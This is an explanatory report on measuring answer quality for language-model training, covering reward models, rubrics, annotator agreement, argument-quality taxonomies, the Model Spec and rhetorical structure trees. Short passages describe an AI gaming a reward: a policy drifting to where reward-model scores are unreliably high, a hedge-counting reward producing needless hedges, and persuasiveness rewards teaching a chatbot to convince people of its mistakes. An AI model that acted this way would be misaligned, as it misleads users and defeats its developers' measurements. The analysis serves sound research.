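# Specifying good model answers with discourse analysis and argumentation theory

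## Two ways to tell a model what a good answer is

Discourse analysis is the part of linguistics that studies how sentences combine into longer texts. Argumentation theory, which draws on logic and rhetoric, studies what makes an argument good. Researchers in both fields have defined qualities that readers usually praise or criticize in loose terms ("well supported", "too cautious", "simplistic") precisely enough for trained readers to mark them in a text. Researchers in argument mining, a younger field within computer science, build programs to do this marking.

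Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learn to predict text from a very large collection of writing. Their developers then train them further to give good answers, which requires some measure of "good". Usually, people compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers could instead name the qualities of a good answer and score each one separately.

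Suppose somebody asks a chatbot, "Does coffee lower the risk of dying early?" Answer A is "Yes. Coffee lowers your risk, so drink three cups a day." Answer B is "Probably a little. Large cohort studies find that coffee drinkers die less often during follow-up, but healthier people may simply drink more coffee." In a cohort study, researchers follow a group of people for years and record what happens to them. They don't assign anyone to drink coffee or abstain, so a difference in deaths could come from the coffee or from something else about the people who drink it. If B is right about the evidence, A is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. But A is short and gives direct advice, so plenty of people might pick it.

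### From a choice to a reward

*Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of how developers train language models on rewards, describes the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback. It starts with people making choices like the one between A and B. This report calls their judgments crowd preference when the people are non-expert raters or ordinary users judging which answer is better overall.

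To turn choices into scores, developers use a formula that goes back to a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Every answer has a score r, and the gap between two scores fixes the probability that a rater prefers one answer to the other:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If A scores 0.4 and B scores 1.4, the gap is −1, so A wins with probability 0.27 and B with probability 0.73. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance, and a gap of 3 gives the higher-scoring answer a 95% chance. The probabilities depend only on the gap, so adding 10 to both scores doesn't change them. A score of 1.4 therefore doesn't show whether B is good by itself.

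A reward model computes these scores. It is typically a language model with an extra output layer that produces a single number for a question and its answer. Developers train it on a large set of raters' recorded choices. For each choice, they calculate a loss, −log P(chosen answer beats rejected answer), and adjust the model's weights to reduce it. With the scores above, the loss is 0.31 if a rater picks B and 1.31 if the rater picks A, so choices that the model predicted badly change the weights more. After training on enough choices, the reward model can score answers that no rater has read.

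Then the training of the chatbot itself begins. Engineers call the language model at this stage the policy. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A common choice of algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which, as Wu notes, limits how far a single update can go. Developers usually also charge the policy for its total drift from the model it started as, so the quantity they maximize, averaged over many answers, is

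r(answer) − β × log(P_policy(answer) / P_start(answer))

where β sets the price of drifting. At β = 0.1, an answer that the policy now writes about 7.4 times as readily as the starting model did costs it 0.2 points of reward. The reason for the charge is that the reward model learned from answers resembling those of the starting model. Its scores for very different text are closer to guesses, and a policy without a leash can wander off to wherever the guesses happen to be high.

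Two shortcuts simplify this process, but neither changes what a comparison contains. Direct preference optimization trains the policy directly on the recorded choices, without a separate reward model. Other developers replace the human raters with an LLM judge, a language model that scores or compares answers. Wu cites work in which this cheaper method performed about as well as human feedback.

A rater who picks B may like its mention of studies, its "probably", or its extra length, but the data record only the choice of B. If raters split evenly between A and B, the two answers get equal fitted scores, and nobody can tell afterwards whether everyone found them about equally good or whether half wanted brevity and half wanted caution. Raters' systematic tastes, good or bad, all go into the same score.

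### Naming the qualities

The alternative starts from constructs. A construct is a quality of text, such as hedging, defined precisely enough for annotators to apply. A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens commitment to a claim, such as "probably" in answer B. "A little" in the same answer is harder to classify because it might weaken the claim or describe the size of the effect. Someone has to decide and add the decision to the annotation guidelines with an example. Several annotators then label the same texts independently. The researchers check how often the labels match, and they usually revise the guidelines and repeat the labeling. It makes sense to build an automatic scorer and test it against the human labels only after this process is finished.

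Scored this way, the two coffee answers differ in several ways. B contains hedges, points to a kind of evidence, and offers a rival explanation for that evidence. A does none of this, and it recommends a dose based on a pattern in who dies. But B names no study and doesn't say how much "a little" is, and an annotator looking for supporting detail would mark it down for both. Separate scores record these details, which an overall choice between the answers would lose, and they let a developer accept A's directness but not its certainty.

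A set of such criteria is a rubric. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to educational measurement, where teachers wanted graders to apply the same standard. It defines a rubric as criteria that are stated in natural language, organized in relation to each other, and split into independent units, each of which a second evaluator can check and should reach the same result. Here we use the word slightly more narrowly, to mean a list of weighted criteria that an evaluator checks an answer against one by one.

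Criteria can be coarse or fine. A holistic rubric for the coffee question would ask for one mark out of ten, which is hardly different from an overall preference, and Chen and colleagues treat holistic rubrics as a forerunner of rubrics proper. An analytic rubric has separate scales, perhaps 1 to 5 for evidence and 1 to 5 for caution. An atomic rubric breaks quality into yes-or-no items, such as whether the answer mentions that coffee drinkers may differ from other people in health. Yes-or-no items are easier to check, but an answer could satisfy this one by mentioning that rival explanation in its last line, after three paragraphs of confident advice.

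The strongest argument for overall preference is that it needs no theory. A rater can dislike an answer for a reason that no linguist has named, and the dislike still counts. With constructs, a quality left off the list has no influence on the score, and choosing the list and the weights is a judgment about values as much as about language. Chen and colleagues mention a finding by Gupta and coworkers that fixed rubrics approximate complex reward functions poorly, which is roughly what one would expect if readers care about more qualities than a short list can hold. The case for constructs therefore has to be that they make it clearer what is being measured and that a good answer needs those qualities, not that they are more complete.

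### Measuring agreement

Clarity of this kind is testable. If a definition is precise enough, independent annotators should give the same labels. Counting matches isn't sufficient, because some matches would turn up even if both people labelled at random. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure that takes its name from the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, corrects for this:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

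Suppose two annotators label ten sentences as hedged or unhedged. They agree that four are hedged and four are unhedged, and they disagree on the other two, so observed disagreement is 2/10, or 0.2. Expected disagreement is the chance that two labels drawn at random from all twenty differ. There are ten labels of each kind, so the chance is 2 × (10 × 10) / (20 × 19) = 0.526. Alpha is 1 − 0.2/0.526, or about 0.62.

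Alpha drops when hedges are rare, even if the annotators still match on 80% of the sentences. If both annotators call eight sentences unhedged and again split on two, the pool holds eighteen "unhedged" labels and two "hedged" ones. The expected disagreement falls to 2 × (18 × 2) / (20 × 19) = 0.189, and alpha drops to about −0.06, slightly worse than chance. This low value is appropriate because the annotators never agreed that a sentence contained a hedge, which the 80% figure alone would hide.

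An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Krippendorff advised researchers to aim for 0.80 and to draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.80, so even the better of the two invented cases falls short. For ratings on a scale, the same formula can count a gap between 1 and 5 as a worse disagreement than a gap between 4 and 5. Alpha can also measure agreement in crowd preference, with "A is better" and "B is better" as the labels, so researchers can compare the two approaches using the same measure.

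Alpha can be low because the guidelines are vague, the annotators are careless, or readers differ about the quality being rated. In the last case, rewriting the guidelines won't help. A high alpha shows that annotators agree, but not that the quality they rated is worth training a model on. For example, two people can agree almost perfectly on the number of commas in an answer, which would be a poor training target for a chatbot.

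### Instructing, evaluating and rewarding

Developers can use a construct as a written instruction, an evaluation target or a training reward, and each use has different requirements. An instruction can be as simple as "say how sure you are". It needs no scorer, only a model that understands and follows it, but developers can't tell from the instruction alone whether the model did so.

An evaluation target requires scoring the model's answers. The developer might count how many answers to health questions express doubt where the evidence is doubtful, and compare this year's model with last year's. A mediocre scorer can still be useful here, since its mistakes don't change the answers it scores.

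A training reward changes the answers a model gives. Suppose a scorer only counts words such as "may" and "probably". It could be tolerable as a rough measure of existing answers, but as a reward it would teach the model to add those words everywhere, even to the statement that Paris is the capital of France. A construct can therefore work well as an evaluation target and fail as a reward, so evidence about one use doesn't automatically apply to another.

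In practice the uses overlap. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, publishes the Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the document as something to train toward and evaluate against, though it is intended mainly for people rather than for the model. Alongside that post, OpenAI released Model Spec Evals, a set of test scenarios meant to cover as many of the document's assertions as possible with a small number of examples.

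### Answer style in the Model Spec

Recent versions of the Model Spec show OpenAI moving part of its guidance on good answers out of written instructions. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) came close to defining constructs. It said that the facts in an answer should not change with how a user phrases the question, that the assistant should be forthright about its confidence, and that it should answer questions with no moral ambiguity or valid opposing view without "excessive qualifications". Like annotation guidelines, it used short examples to show which answers were acceptable. In one, a user asks whether tall people should be allowed to play sports. The assistant should say that of course they should, and an answer that opens by calling the question complex is a violation.

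OpenAI said in March 2026 that a model could adjust its default tone and style based on hints from the conversation, but could set aside truthfulness and objectivity only if explicitly instructed to. The company also said that some guidance had become unnecessary. For example, it had once advised models to show their work before answering hard calculation problems, but newer models learned to do this through reinforcement learning.

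On October 29, 2026, OpenAI retired most of the detailed style guidance in its Model Spec and rebuilt the document on five values. The foundation is faithfulness to what people intend, and the other four are minimizing harm, being honest and transparent, supporting people's agency, and acting with care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* gives the general reason that models now take more consequential actions and must "go beyond just interpreting the specific instructions they receive". They need to understand intentions and values well enough to use judgment in situations the instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that style should now adapt to what people prefer.

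That seems to favor preference over definitions, but only for part of what makes an answer good. In Newsroom America's account, honesty and transparency include being truthful about what the model is uncertain about. Objectivity also remains a stronger default. A user can ask for one side of a question, but the model should not take a side because it guesses that the user wants to hear it. In the coffee question, the person asking can decide how long and warm the answer should be, but not whether A's unqualified "yes" is acceptable, because the fault there is in what it claims.

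What counts as style is open to dispute. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compares the old and new texts and objects that the company cut back passages on loving humanity and being curious as matters of style, which he thinks they are not. He finds the new version similar to the old one overall. His main complaint is that many of the new examples have such obvious answers that they don't teach a model or a reader what to do in a hard case. Annotation guidelines have the same problem when they illustrate only clear hedges, because they don't help annotators with unclear ones such as "a little".

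OpenAI kept steering style after it began writing less about it. On the same day, according to the release notes collected in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), it updated GPT-6 for free users to give more concise and less flattering responses. In March the company had listed sycophancy, personality and style among the things it tests for. It can drop a quality from its written instructions and still evaluate models for it, so the October change is weak evidence about whether constructs make good measures. The March post is more of a challenge, because OpenAI wrote there that explicit rules will not always capture everything that matters about model behavior, and its first example of a skill beyond such rules was communicating uncertainty well.

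## How argumentation theory defines and scores a good argument

People have been trying to define what makes an argument good since Aristotle, so there are unusually many definitions of argument quality. Annotators have also applied the definitions to thousands of real arguments, and their scores show how precise the definitions are in practice.

### Where the definitions come from

In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the British philosopher Stephen Toulmin divided an argument into several parts. The claim is the statement the speaker wants others to accept, the data are the facts that support it, and the warrant is the general rule that connects the two. In answer B to the coffee question, the claim is that coffee probably lowers the risk of early death a little, and the data are the cohort results. The warrant is unstated, but it would be something like "if people with a habit die less often,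 the habit probably protects them", which few epidemiologists would accept without conditions. Toulmin also included a qualifier, such as B's "probably", and a rebuttal, meaning the circumstances in which the warrant fails. B's remark about healthier people is a rebuttal.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic* describes Toulmin's book as a touchstone for informal logic, the study of everyday arguments rather than formal proofs. In formal logic, an argument is sound if its premises are true and its conclusion necessarily follows from them. Few everyday arguments meet that standard. Ralph Johnson and Anthony Blair, who championed informal logic, used a less strict test: the premises should be acceptable, relevant to the conclusion, and sufficient for drawing it. A premise is acceptable if the audience would be rational to believe it. Theorists prefer "acceptable" to "true"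 because people often can't establish whether a premise is true while they are arguing. An argument that passes the test is cogent. Šuster (2018), in *On a Consequence in a Broad Sense*, calls cogency the central norm of informal logic but also a loose one, which suggests it may be hard to annotate.

The Canadian philosopher Douglas Walton worked on a smaller scale, cataloguing recurring patterns of argument and attaching critical questions to each. For an argument from correlation to cause, the questions are whether the correlation is real, whether it could be a coincidence, and whether some third factor could cause both. B includes the last question, and A includes none of them. Critical questions are the closest thing in this literature to a checklist, but an annotator has to recognize the pattern to choose the right list.

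The Dutch scholars Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst treated argument as something two people do together. Their theory, pragma-dialectics, has ten rules for a critical discussion, in which people who disagree try to settle the matter on its merits. For example, neither person may stop the other from expressing doubt, and anyone who makes a claim must defend it when asked and withdraw it if the defense fails. In their theory, a fallacy is a breach of any of these rules. Researchers have since trained language models to avoid fallacies. If a user replied to answer A with "How do you know?", a chatbot that just repeated its advice would break the rule about defending claims.

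### Cogency, effectiveness and reasonableness

By the 2010s, researchers in argument mining had built programs to score the organization of essays, the persuasiveness of forum posts and other qualities, but they had no common set of definitions. Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017) surveyed this work and the theories behind it in *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language*, and merged them into one taxonomy with three main qualities. Cogency is the logical quality of an argument and is defined by Johnson and Blair's test, almost unchanged. Effectiveness is the rhetorical quality and is based mainly on Aristotle. Reasonableness is the dialectical quality, meaning how well an argument contributes to a discussion, and is based on pragma-dialectics.

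Each of the three has its own subdimensions, making fifteen dimensions to score, including overall quality. "Local" qualities concern the link between premises and conclusion within an argument, and "global" qualities its place in the wider debate. The last column gives Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement, for the corpus that Wachsmuth and colleagues built to try out the definitions.

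| Quality | An argument has it if | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| **Cogency** | its premises are acceptable, relevant and sufficient | 0.44 |
| Local acceptability | its premises are rationally worthy of belief | 0.46 |
| Local relevance | its premises count for or against the conclusion | 0.47 |
| Local sufficiency | its premises together make it rational to draw the conclusion | 0.44 |
| **Effectiveness** | it persuades the audience of the author's position, or strengthens their agreement | 0.45 |
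| Credibility | it makes the author worthy of belief | 0.37 |
| Emotional appeal | it creates feelings that open the audience to the argument | 0.26 |
| Clarity | its language is correct and mostly unambiguous, without needless complexity or digression | 0.35 |
| Appropriateness | its language supports credibility and emotion and is in proportion to the issue | 0.36 |
| Arrangement | it gives the issue, the arguments and the conclusion in the right order | 0.39 |
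| **Reasonableness** | it helps to resolve the issue sufficiently and in a way the audience can accept | 0.50 |
| Global acceptability | the audience accepts both the use of these arguments and the way the author puts them | 0.44 |
| Global relevance | it helps people to reach a final conclusion | 0.42 |
| Global sufficiency | it adequately rebuts the counterarguments that one could expect | 0.27 |
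| **Overall quality** | it is good all things considered | 0.51 |

Wachsmuth and colleagues left "strength" out of their taxonomy because theorists use the word both for arguments that do persuade people and for arguments that ought to. The taxonomy instead separates effectiveness from cogency, a distinction that crowd preference doesn't capture.

### Scoring the coffee answers

Ng, Lauscher and colleagues (2020) turned each subdimension into a plain question in *Creating a Domain-diverse Corpus for Theory-based Argument Quality Assessment*. For cogency, the annotator considers whether the justifications are believable, are relevant to the author's point, and provide enough support to draw a conclusion. Below, we score the two coffee answers for cogency from 1 (low) to 3 (high) to show how much an annotator has to decide.

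Answer A was "Yes. Coffee lowers your risk, so drink three cups a day." Its conclusion is the advice, and its one premise is that coffee lowers your risk. That premise gets 1 for acceptability because the evidence shows only a correlation between drinking coffee and a lower risk of death, not that coffee is the cause. It gets 3 for relevance because a lower risk of death would be a good reason to drink coffee. It gets 1 for sufficiency because, even if true, it wouldn't justify three cups rather than one, and the advice makes no exception for people who tolerate coffee badly. A cogency score of 1 seems right.

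B's premise is that coffee drinkers died less often in large cohort studies. If that is true, acceptability is 3, although an annotator who wants to see a study named might give 2. Relevance is 3. Sufficiency is harder to score. B's conclusion, "probably a little", is modest and needs less support than A's "yes", but B also includes a reason to doubt its own evidence, without any indication of how serious that reason is. The evidence may support only "possibly". A score of 2 or 3 is defensible for both sufficiency and overall cogency.

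An annotator could also read "coffee lowers your risk" as A's conclusion. Then A has no premises, so it isn't an argument and there is nothing to score. Two people can agree about coffee and still give different scores because they divided the text in different places.

### Experts scoring debate posts

To test the taxonomy, Wachsmuth and colleagues built the Dagstuhl corpus, named after the seminar where the work began. It contains 320 posts from online debate portals on 16 issues, such as whether to ban plastic water bottles. For each side of each issue, they chose the five posts that crowd workers had found most convincing and five lower-ranked posts.

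Seven of the researchers first practiced on 20 comments from another source. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was no higher than 0.22 for any quality. They discussed the results, rewrote the guidelines, and chose three of the group to score the corpus from 1 to 3. All three considered 304 of the posts to be arguments. On those posts, alpha ranged from 0.26 for emotional appeal to 0.51 for overall quality. Both figures are well below Krippendorff's minimum of 0.667, even though each was calculated from only the two annotators who agreed most on that quality.

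The researchers also report that at least two of the three annotators agreed on a score 87.5% to 98% of the time. Chance could explain much of this agreement, because three annotators choosing randomly among three possible scores would produce a majority 78% of the time, and more often if one score is common.

Annotators agreed more on overall quality than on any of the other fourteen qualities, which is some evidence against the idea that narrower definitions are easier to apply. Wachsmuth and colleagues suggest that working through the other qualities helped annotators judge the whole. That may be right, but they didn't test it by having anyone score overall quality without the taxonomy. The three main qualities were also hard to tell apart. Cogency and effectiveness had a correlation of 0.81, although a persuasive argument can have bad premises. Good debaters may do both well, or annotators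 who like a post may score it higher on every quality.

Length also partly predicts the expert scores. Wachsmuth and Werner (2020), in *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments*, trained simple programs to predict these scores from the text. Always guessing the average gave an error of 0.45 points for overall quality. Using only measures of length reduced the error to 0.36, and adding features such as vocabulary, spelling and pronouns did not improve on that (0.37). A longer post has room for more reasons, so some connection between length and quality is legitimate, but a scorer trained on these data could get most of its accuracy by counting words.

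### Adding the crowd

Three people are a small sample. In *Argumentation Quality Assessment*, Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017) had ten crowd workers do the same task, scoring each of the 304 arguments on all fifteen qualities. For overall quality, the average crowd score agreed with the average expert score at an alpha of 0.43, close to the level of agreement among the experts. For effectiveness, alpha was only 0.13. When the researchers split the ten ratings into two groups of five, one group agreed with the experts on overall quality at 0.43 and the other at 0.28, so five ratings per argument were too few.

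The largest collection scored with the taxonomy is GAQCorpus, from the writing-software company Grammarly. *Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic* (Lauscher, Ng and colleagues, 2020) describes its 5,285 arguments: 2,100 debate posts, 2,085 answers from the website Yahoo! Answers, and 1,100 restaurant reviews. Linguists and crowd workers scored the arguments, with about 1,100 scored by both groups. After many pilots, the researchers cut the fifteen scores to four (the three main qualities and overall quality), kept the subdimensions as questions for annotators to consider, and moved to a five-point scale.

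The simpler instructions seem to have helped. When new workers rescored 200 of the Dagstuhl arguments on the old three-point scale, agreement between the crowd average and the experts was 0.46 for cogency and 0.48 for effectiveness, compared with 0.27 and 0.13 in the earlier crowd study. In the new corpus, agreement between the linguists and the crowd depended heavily on the kind of text. It was between 0.42 and 0.53 for the Yahoo! answers, just over 0.3 for the reviews, and at most 0.21 for the debate posts.

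Crowd workers made fewer distinctions than the linguists. For debate posts, the correlations among the crowd's four average scores ranged from 0.83 to 0.96, so the four scores contained little more information than one. Crowd workers who are asked for separate scores may therefore not judge each quality separately.

### What crowd rankings track

Other researchers gave crowd workers no definitions. In an earlier study, workers had picked the more convincing of two debate posts and explained why. Habernal and Gurevych (2016), in *What makes a convincing argument?*, split those explanations into short units, developed categories from them rather than from theory, and paid 776 workers to sort 26,000 units. The resulting dataset, UKPConvArg2, has 9,111 pairs of arguments and 17 labels, such as "unclear", "off-topic" and "sticks to the topic". By far the most common label is for arguments with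 more details, facts or examples, or better reasoning. This label is so broad that it doesn't distinguish a relevant fact from a long list of facts.

Since the Dagstuhl posts came from the same source, Wachsmuth and colleagues could compare 736 of these crowd choices with the expert scores. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the experts always scored the crowd's choice higher and 0 if they scored it lower as often as higher. Tau was highest for overall quality (0.64), then reasonableness (0.63). It was 0.59 for both cogency and effectiveness, and lowest for emotional appeal (0.38). The reasons workers gave spontaneously also fit the theory fairly well. For example, when workers called an argument abusive, the experts always gave it the lower score for global acceptability. But posts that workers called off-topic scored low on both local and global relevance, which suggests that the distinction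 between the two means little outside the guidelines.

IBM collected argument rankings for its debating software. *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (Toledo, Gretz and colleagues, 2019) introduced a dataset of 5,300 arguments, and *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking* (Gretz, Friedman and colleagues, 2019) followed with 30,497 short arguments on 71 topics. For the larger dataset, ten workers read each argument and said whether they would recommend that a friend use it, word for word, in a speech on that side. Their agreement was very low, with an average kappa (another measure corrected for chance) of 0.12.

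Ng and colleagues report that the IBM team scored 100 of its arguments with the taxonomy and found that effectiveness correlated most strongly with the IBM rankings. Lauscher and colleagues then trained a model on GAQCorpus and used it to score IBM's arguments. The model's scores for effectiveness and overall quality each had a correlation of 0.313 with the crowd's ranking, compared with 0.311 for cogency and 0.304 for reasonableness, but these differences are too small to mean much.

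So crowd rankings track a general impression of quality, and the question asked may shift them toward persuasiveness or reasonableness. People choosing a line for a speech have a reason to care about persuasion, but people choosing the more convincing of two posts leaned slightly toward reasonableness, even though "convincing" sounds like a word for effectiveness. A developer can keep the easy format of picking one of two answers but ask about a particular quality instead of overall preference. For its corpus, the research group Webis (2020) derived separate logical, rhetorical and dialectical scores for 1,271 arguments from 42,000 pairwise judgments.

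### Noise or legitimate difference

Averaging many ratings will help if agreement is this low mostly because of noise. But if readers legitimately differ about what makes an argument good, the average may not match anyone's view, and the researcher has to decide whose view to use.

*Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (Romberg, Maurer and colleagues, 2025) argues for taking differences between annotators' ratings seriously. It reviews 103 datasets of argument quality. Only 24 include the individual ratings, while the others give just a combined label or one taken from existing web data. The researchers found no information about the annotators' backgrounds for 45 datasets, and the creators of three had removed annotators for disagreeing with their peers. English appears in 89 datasets, and German, the next most common language, appears in 13.

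They also ran a pilot study on the choice of annotators. By then, the experts, students new to the field, and crowd workers had all scored the Dagstuhl arguments. Romberg and colleagues calculated alpha across all the annotators in each group, not just the pair that agreed most.

| Annotators | Cogency | Effectiveness | Reasonableness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
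| Students | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Crowd workers | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| All three groups | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

The crowd workers here had definitions of every quality, yet they agreed with each other about as poorly as IBM's workers, who answered a single yes-or-no question. The comparison is rough because the texts and agreement measures differ, but it offers no evidence that definitions alone make untrained raters consistent.

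Romberg and colleagues then tested how closely a hypothetical program that perfectly reproduces one group's average scores would match another group's. A program that matched the experts perfectly would miss the students' average for overall quality by 0.69 points, about a third of the scale's range, and the crowd's by 0.43. An LLM judge that does well against one group's labels could therefore do badly against another's.

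Some of the disagreement is noise. Simplifying the instructions for GAQCorpus improved agreement on the same arguments, which wouldn't have happened if the disagreement came entirely from differences in values. Ng and colleagues report that some of their linguists marked down arguments about whether Batman is better than Superman because the topic was trivial, while others marked them up because it is hard to argue seriously about such a topic. Guidelines that told annotators to ignore the topic's importance would remove this difference.

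But carelessness can't explain all of the disagreement. IBM's workers also had to say which side each argument was on, and there the average kappa was 0.83, so they understood the arguments but disagreed about whether they were good. Ng and colleagues give another example, in which two linguists, neither of them careless, rated a defense of government censorship written in a tone that could be ironic. One took it at face value and gave it 1 out of 5 for effectiveness. The other thought the irony worked and gave it 5.

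Romberg and colleagues take the modest agreement among the Dagstuhl experts, who wrote the taxonomy, as a clear sign of subjectivity, but say they didn't measure how much of the disagreement is error. Their conclusion is slightly premature, because people can apply a vague definition inconsistently even when they wrote it, and "rationally worthy of being believed" can be interpreted in many ways. A more direct test would be to have people score the same arguments again a few weeks later. The differences between people would be real if they agreed with their own earlier scores much better than with other people's, and otherwise the scores would mostly be noise.

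A score's reliability depends on how many ratings it combines. Gretz and colleagues randomly split the ten judgments of each IBM argument into two groups of five, and the resulting scores had a correlation of 0.42. By the standard formula for combining ratings, the reliability of all ten is about 0.59. That is enough to separate very good arguments from very bad ones but not to rank two decent ones. When two arguments' scores differed by 0.25 or less on a scale from 0 to 1, a new set of workers picked the higher-scoring one only 66% of the time.

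People may agree more easily on an argument's faults than on its merits. In *Bad Arguments and Objectively Bad Arguments*, Hoffmann and Catrambone (2023) accept for the sake of argument that nobody can set criteria for good arguments, and propose eight for recognizing bad ones. The crowd workers' written reasons also suggest this. Tau with the experts' overall scores was 0.94 when workers faulted an argument as abusive, but 0.65 when they praised one for more detail or better reasoning. Wachsmuth and colleagues caution that tau comes out too high for rare labels, and only 34 cases were labeled abusive, against 536 for detail. If the pattern holds, criteria an answer meets by avoiding a fault (absence-based) would be more reliable than criteria it meets by including something (presence-based).

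### From debate posts to chatbot answers

Many chatbot answers don't defend a side the way a debate post does. If somebody asks why coffee keeps people awake, a good answer takes the effect for granted and explains that caffeine blocks the receptors for adenosine, a substance that makes people sleepy. The answer has no disputed conclusion for premises to support, but an annotator can still judge whether its statements are believable, its language is clear and its order makes sense. Sufficiency, however, would have to mean that the mechanism accounts for the effect, which is a new construct that needs its own guidelines.

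To find suitable Yahoo! answers, Ng and colleagues picked three categories with plenty of controversial questions and had ten workers judge whether 100 question-and-answer pairs from each contained an argument. A majority of the workers saw an argument in 70% of the pairs about law and ethics, 40% of those about sociology and 34% of those about society and culture. The share is presumably lower among ordinary chatbot requests, since many people ask for a recipe or a summary.

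The researchers also counted advice as an argument if the writer justified it. This rule is sensible for chatbots, and answer A qualifies under it. The good agreement on Yahoo! answers is also encouraging, but it was measured on answers that users had chosen as the best and that most raters had already judged to be arguments.

Cogency applies well to any answer that draws a conclusion, including medical, legal and product advice. Effectiveness fits less well because by definition it rewards persuading the audience, whether or not the conclusion is justified. A chatbot that learned to maximize it would get better at convincing people of its mistakes. Credibility has a similar problem in practice. Habernal and Gurevych's data has a single label for "more credible" and "more confident", because the workers' explanations didn't distinguish them, so A's flat "yes" could earn that label.

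Global sufficiency needs rewording for model answers. An argument meets this criterion by rebutting the objections that readers could expect, but B raises an objection and leaves it open. The linguists gave a debate post the minimum score for reasonableness partly because it mentioned a counterargument without answering it. That is a weakness in a debate, but nobody can fully rebut B's objection using cohort data, and requiring a rebuttal would push the model to invent one. A better criterion would be whether the answer mentions the main objections and states how much they weaken the conclusion.

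### Norms for the conversation

Some researchers want to apply argumentation theory to a model's behavior throughout a conversation, rather than to scoring a single answer. In *Toward Reasonable Parrots* (2025), Elena Musi, Wachsmuth and colleagues argue that current language models are poorly suited to arguing with people, and that they should support people's critical thinking instead of replacing it. Their "reasonable parrots" would follow principles of relevance, responsibility and freedom, which resemble the pragma-dialectical rules about staying on the point, defending claims and allowing doubt. This position paper proposes a design but gives no evidence that users would reason better.

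In *Towards Dialogues for Joint Human-AI Reasoning and Value Alignment* (2024), Elfia Bezou-Vrakatseli, Oana Cocarascu and Sanjay Modgil propose that work on human-AI dialogue should move from persuasion to inquiry, particularly for decisions with an ethical side. The distinction comes from Walton and the logician Erik Krabbe, who classified dialogues by their goals. In a persuasion dialogue each side tries to win the other over, while in an inquiry dialogue the participants work together to find out what is true. B's open objection would be a contribution to an inquiry, because it shows the other person what to look into next. Making inquiry the goal avoids the trouble with effectiveness, but inquiry unfolds over several turns, and the annotated corpora mostly consist of single posts read in isolation.

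The philosophers Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel doubt that one set of norms could cover every conversation. Their paper *In Conversation with Artificial Intelligence* (2023) draws on the philosophy of language to consider what a conversational agent should aim at in scientific discussion, democratic debate and creative storytelling. Scientific standards of evidence would be out of place in a ghost story, and a political discussion also depends on how people with different values treat each other. On this view, a scorer has to identify the kind of discourse before choosing criteria or weights. Even the coffee question mixes two kinds. Whether coffee lowers mortality is a scientific question, so B's caution is appropriate, but whether somebody should drink three cups a day also depends on how well they sleep and how much they like coffee.

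## How supporting detail is identified in a text

Before an annotator can judge whether an answer supports its conclusion well enough, someone has to decide which words state the conclusion and which support it. This was already hard for answer A to the coffee question, where readers could disagree about whether it contained a premise. Researchers have mainly done this by drawing the whole text as a tree, labeling claims and premises, or giving each sentence a role.

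### Drawing a text as a tree

The linguists William Mann and Sandra Thompson set out Rhetorical Structure Theory (RST) in 1988. An RST annotator cuts a text into elementary discourse units, which are roughly clauses, then joins neighboring units into larger spans until one tree covers the whole text. The annotator labels each join with a rhetorical relation, which is the function one span serves for another, such as cause or contrast. In most relations, one span (the nucleus) matters more to the writer's purpose, and the other (the satellite) supports it. In a few, such as the relation between items in a list, the spans are equally important.

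*Building a Discourse-Tagged Corpus in the Framework of Rhetorical Structure Theory*, by Carlson, Marcu and Okurowski, describes the best-known collection of these trees, the RST Discourse Treebank, which was made from 385 news articles. Building it required detailed rules for dividing text into units, because a writer can put the same content into two sentences or a single clause. "Profits grew. This pleased analysts" has two units, but "The growth in profits pleased analysts" has one. A clause that serves as the subject or object of a verb stays in that verb's unit, and a phrase gets its own unit only if it opens with a strong marker such as "because of". The full guidelines run to more than 80 pages and cover 78 relations in 16 classes.

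Answer B to the coffee question has three units:

1. Probably a little.
2. Large cohort studies find that coffee drinkers die less often during follow-up,
3. but healthier people may simply drink more coffee.

Unit 1 stands for a full clause ("Coffee probably lowers the risk a little"), though it isn't one itself. Some annotators might also start a new unit after "find", because Carlson and colleagues treat reporting clauses such as "she said" as separate units.

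To label the joins, an annotator can use the RST site's *Relation Definitions*. Evidence applies if readers might not believe the nucleus enough, will find the satellite credible, and will believe the nucleus more after reading the satellite. Unit 2 does this for unit 1. Concession applies if the writer admits something that seems to conflict with the nucleus but stands by the nucleus anyway, which roughly fits unit 3. This gives the following tree:

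```
Units 1-3
|-- Unit 1 (nucleus): Probably a little.
|-- Units 2-3 (satellite: Evidence)
    |-- Unit 2 (nucleus): Large cohort studies find ...
    |-- Unit 3 (satellite: Concession): but healthier people ...
```

There is a good case for a different tree. The remark about healthier people conflicts with the idea that coffee is the reason coffee drinkers die less often, not with the finding that they do. An annotator who follows the argument would therefore join units 1 and 2 first, as claim and Evidence, and attach unit 3 to the pair as a Concession. The tree above is what an annotator would build by finishing each sentence before linking it to the next, as Carlson and colleagues' annotators preferred to do with long documents.

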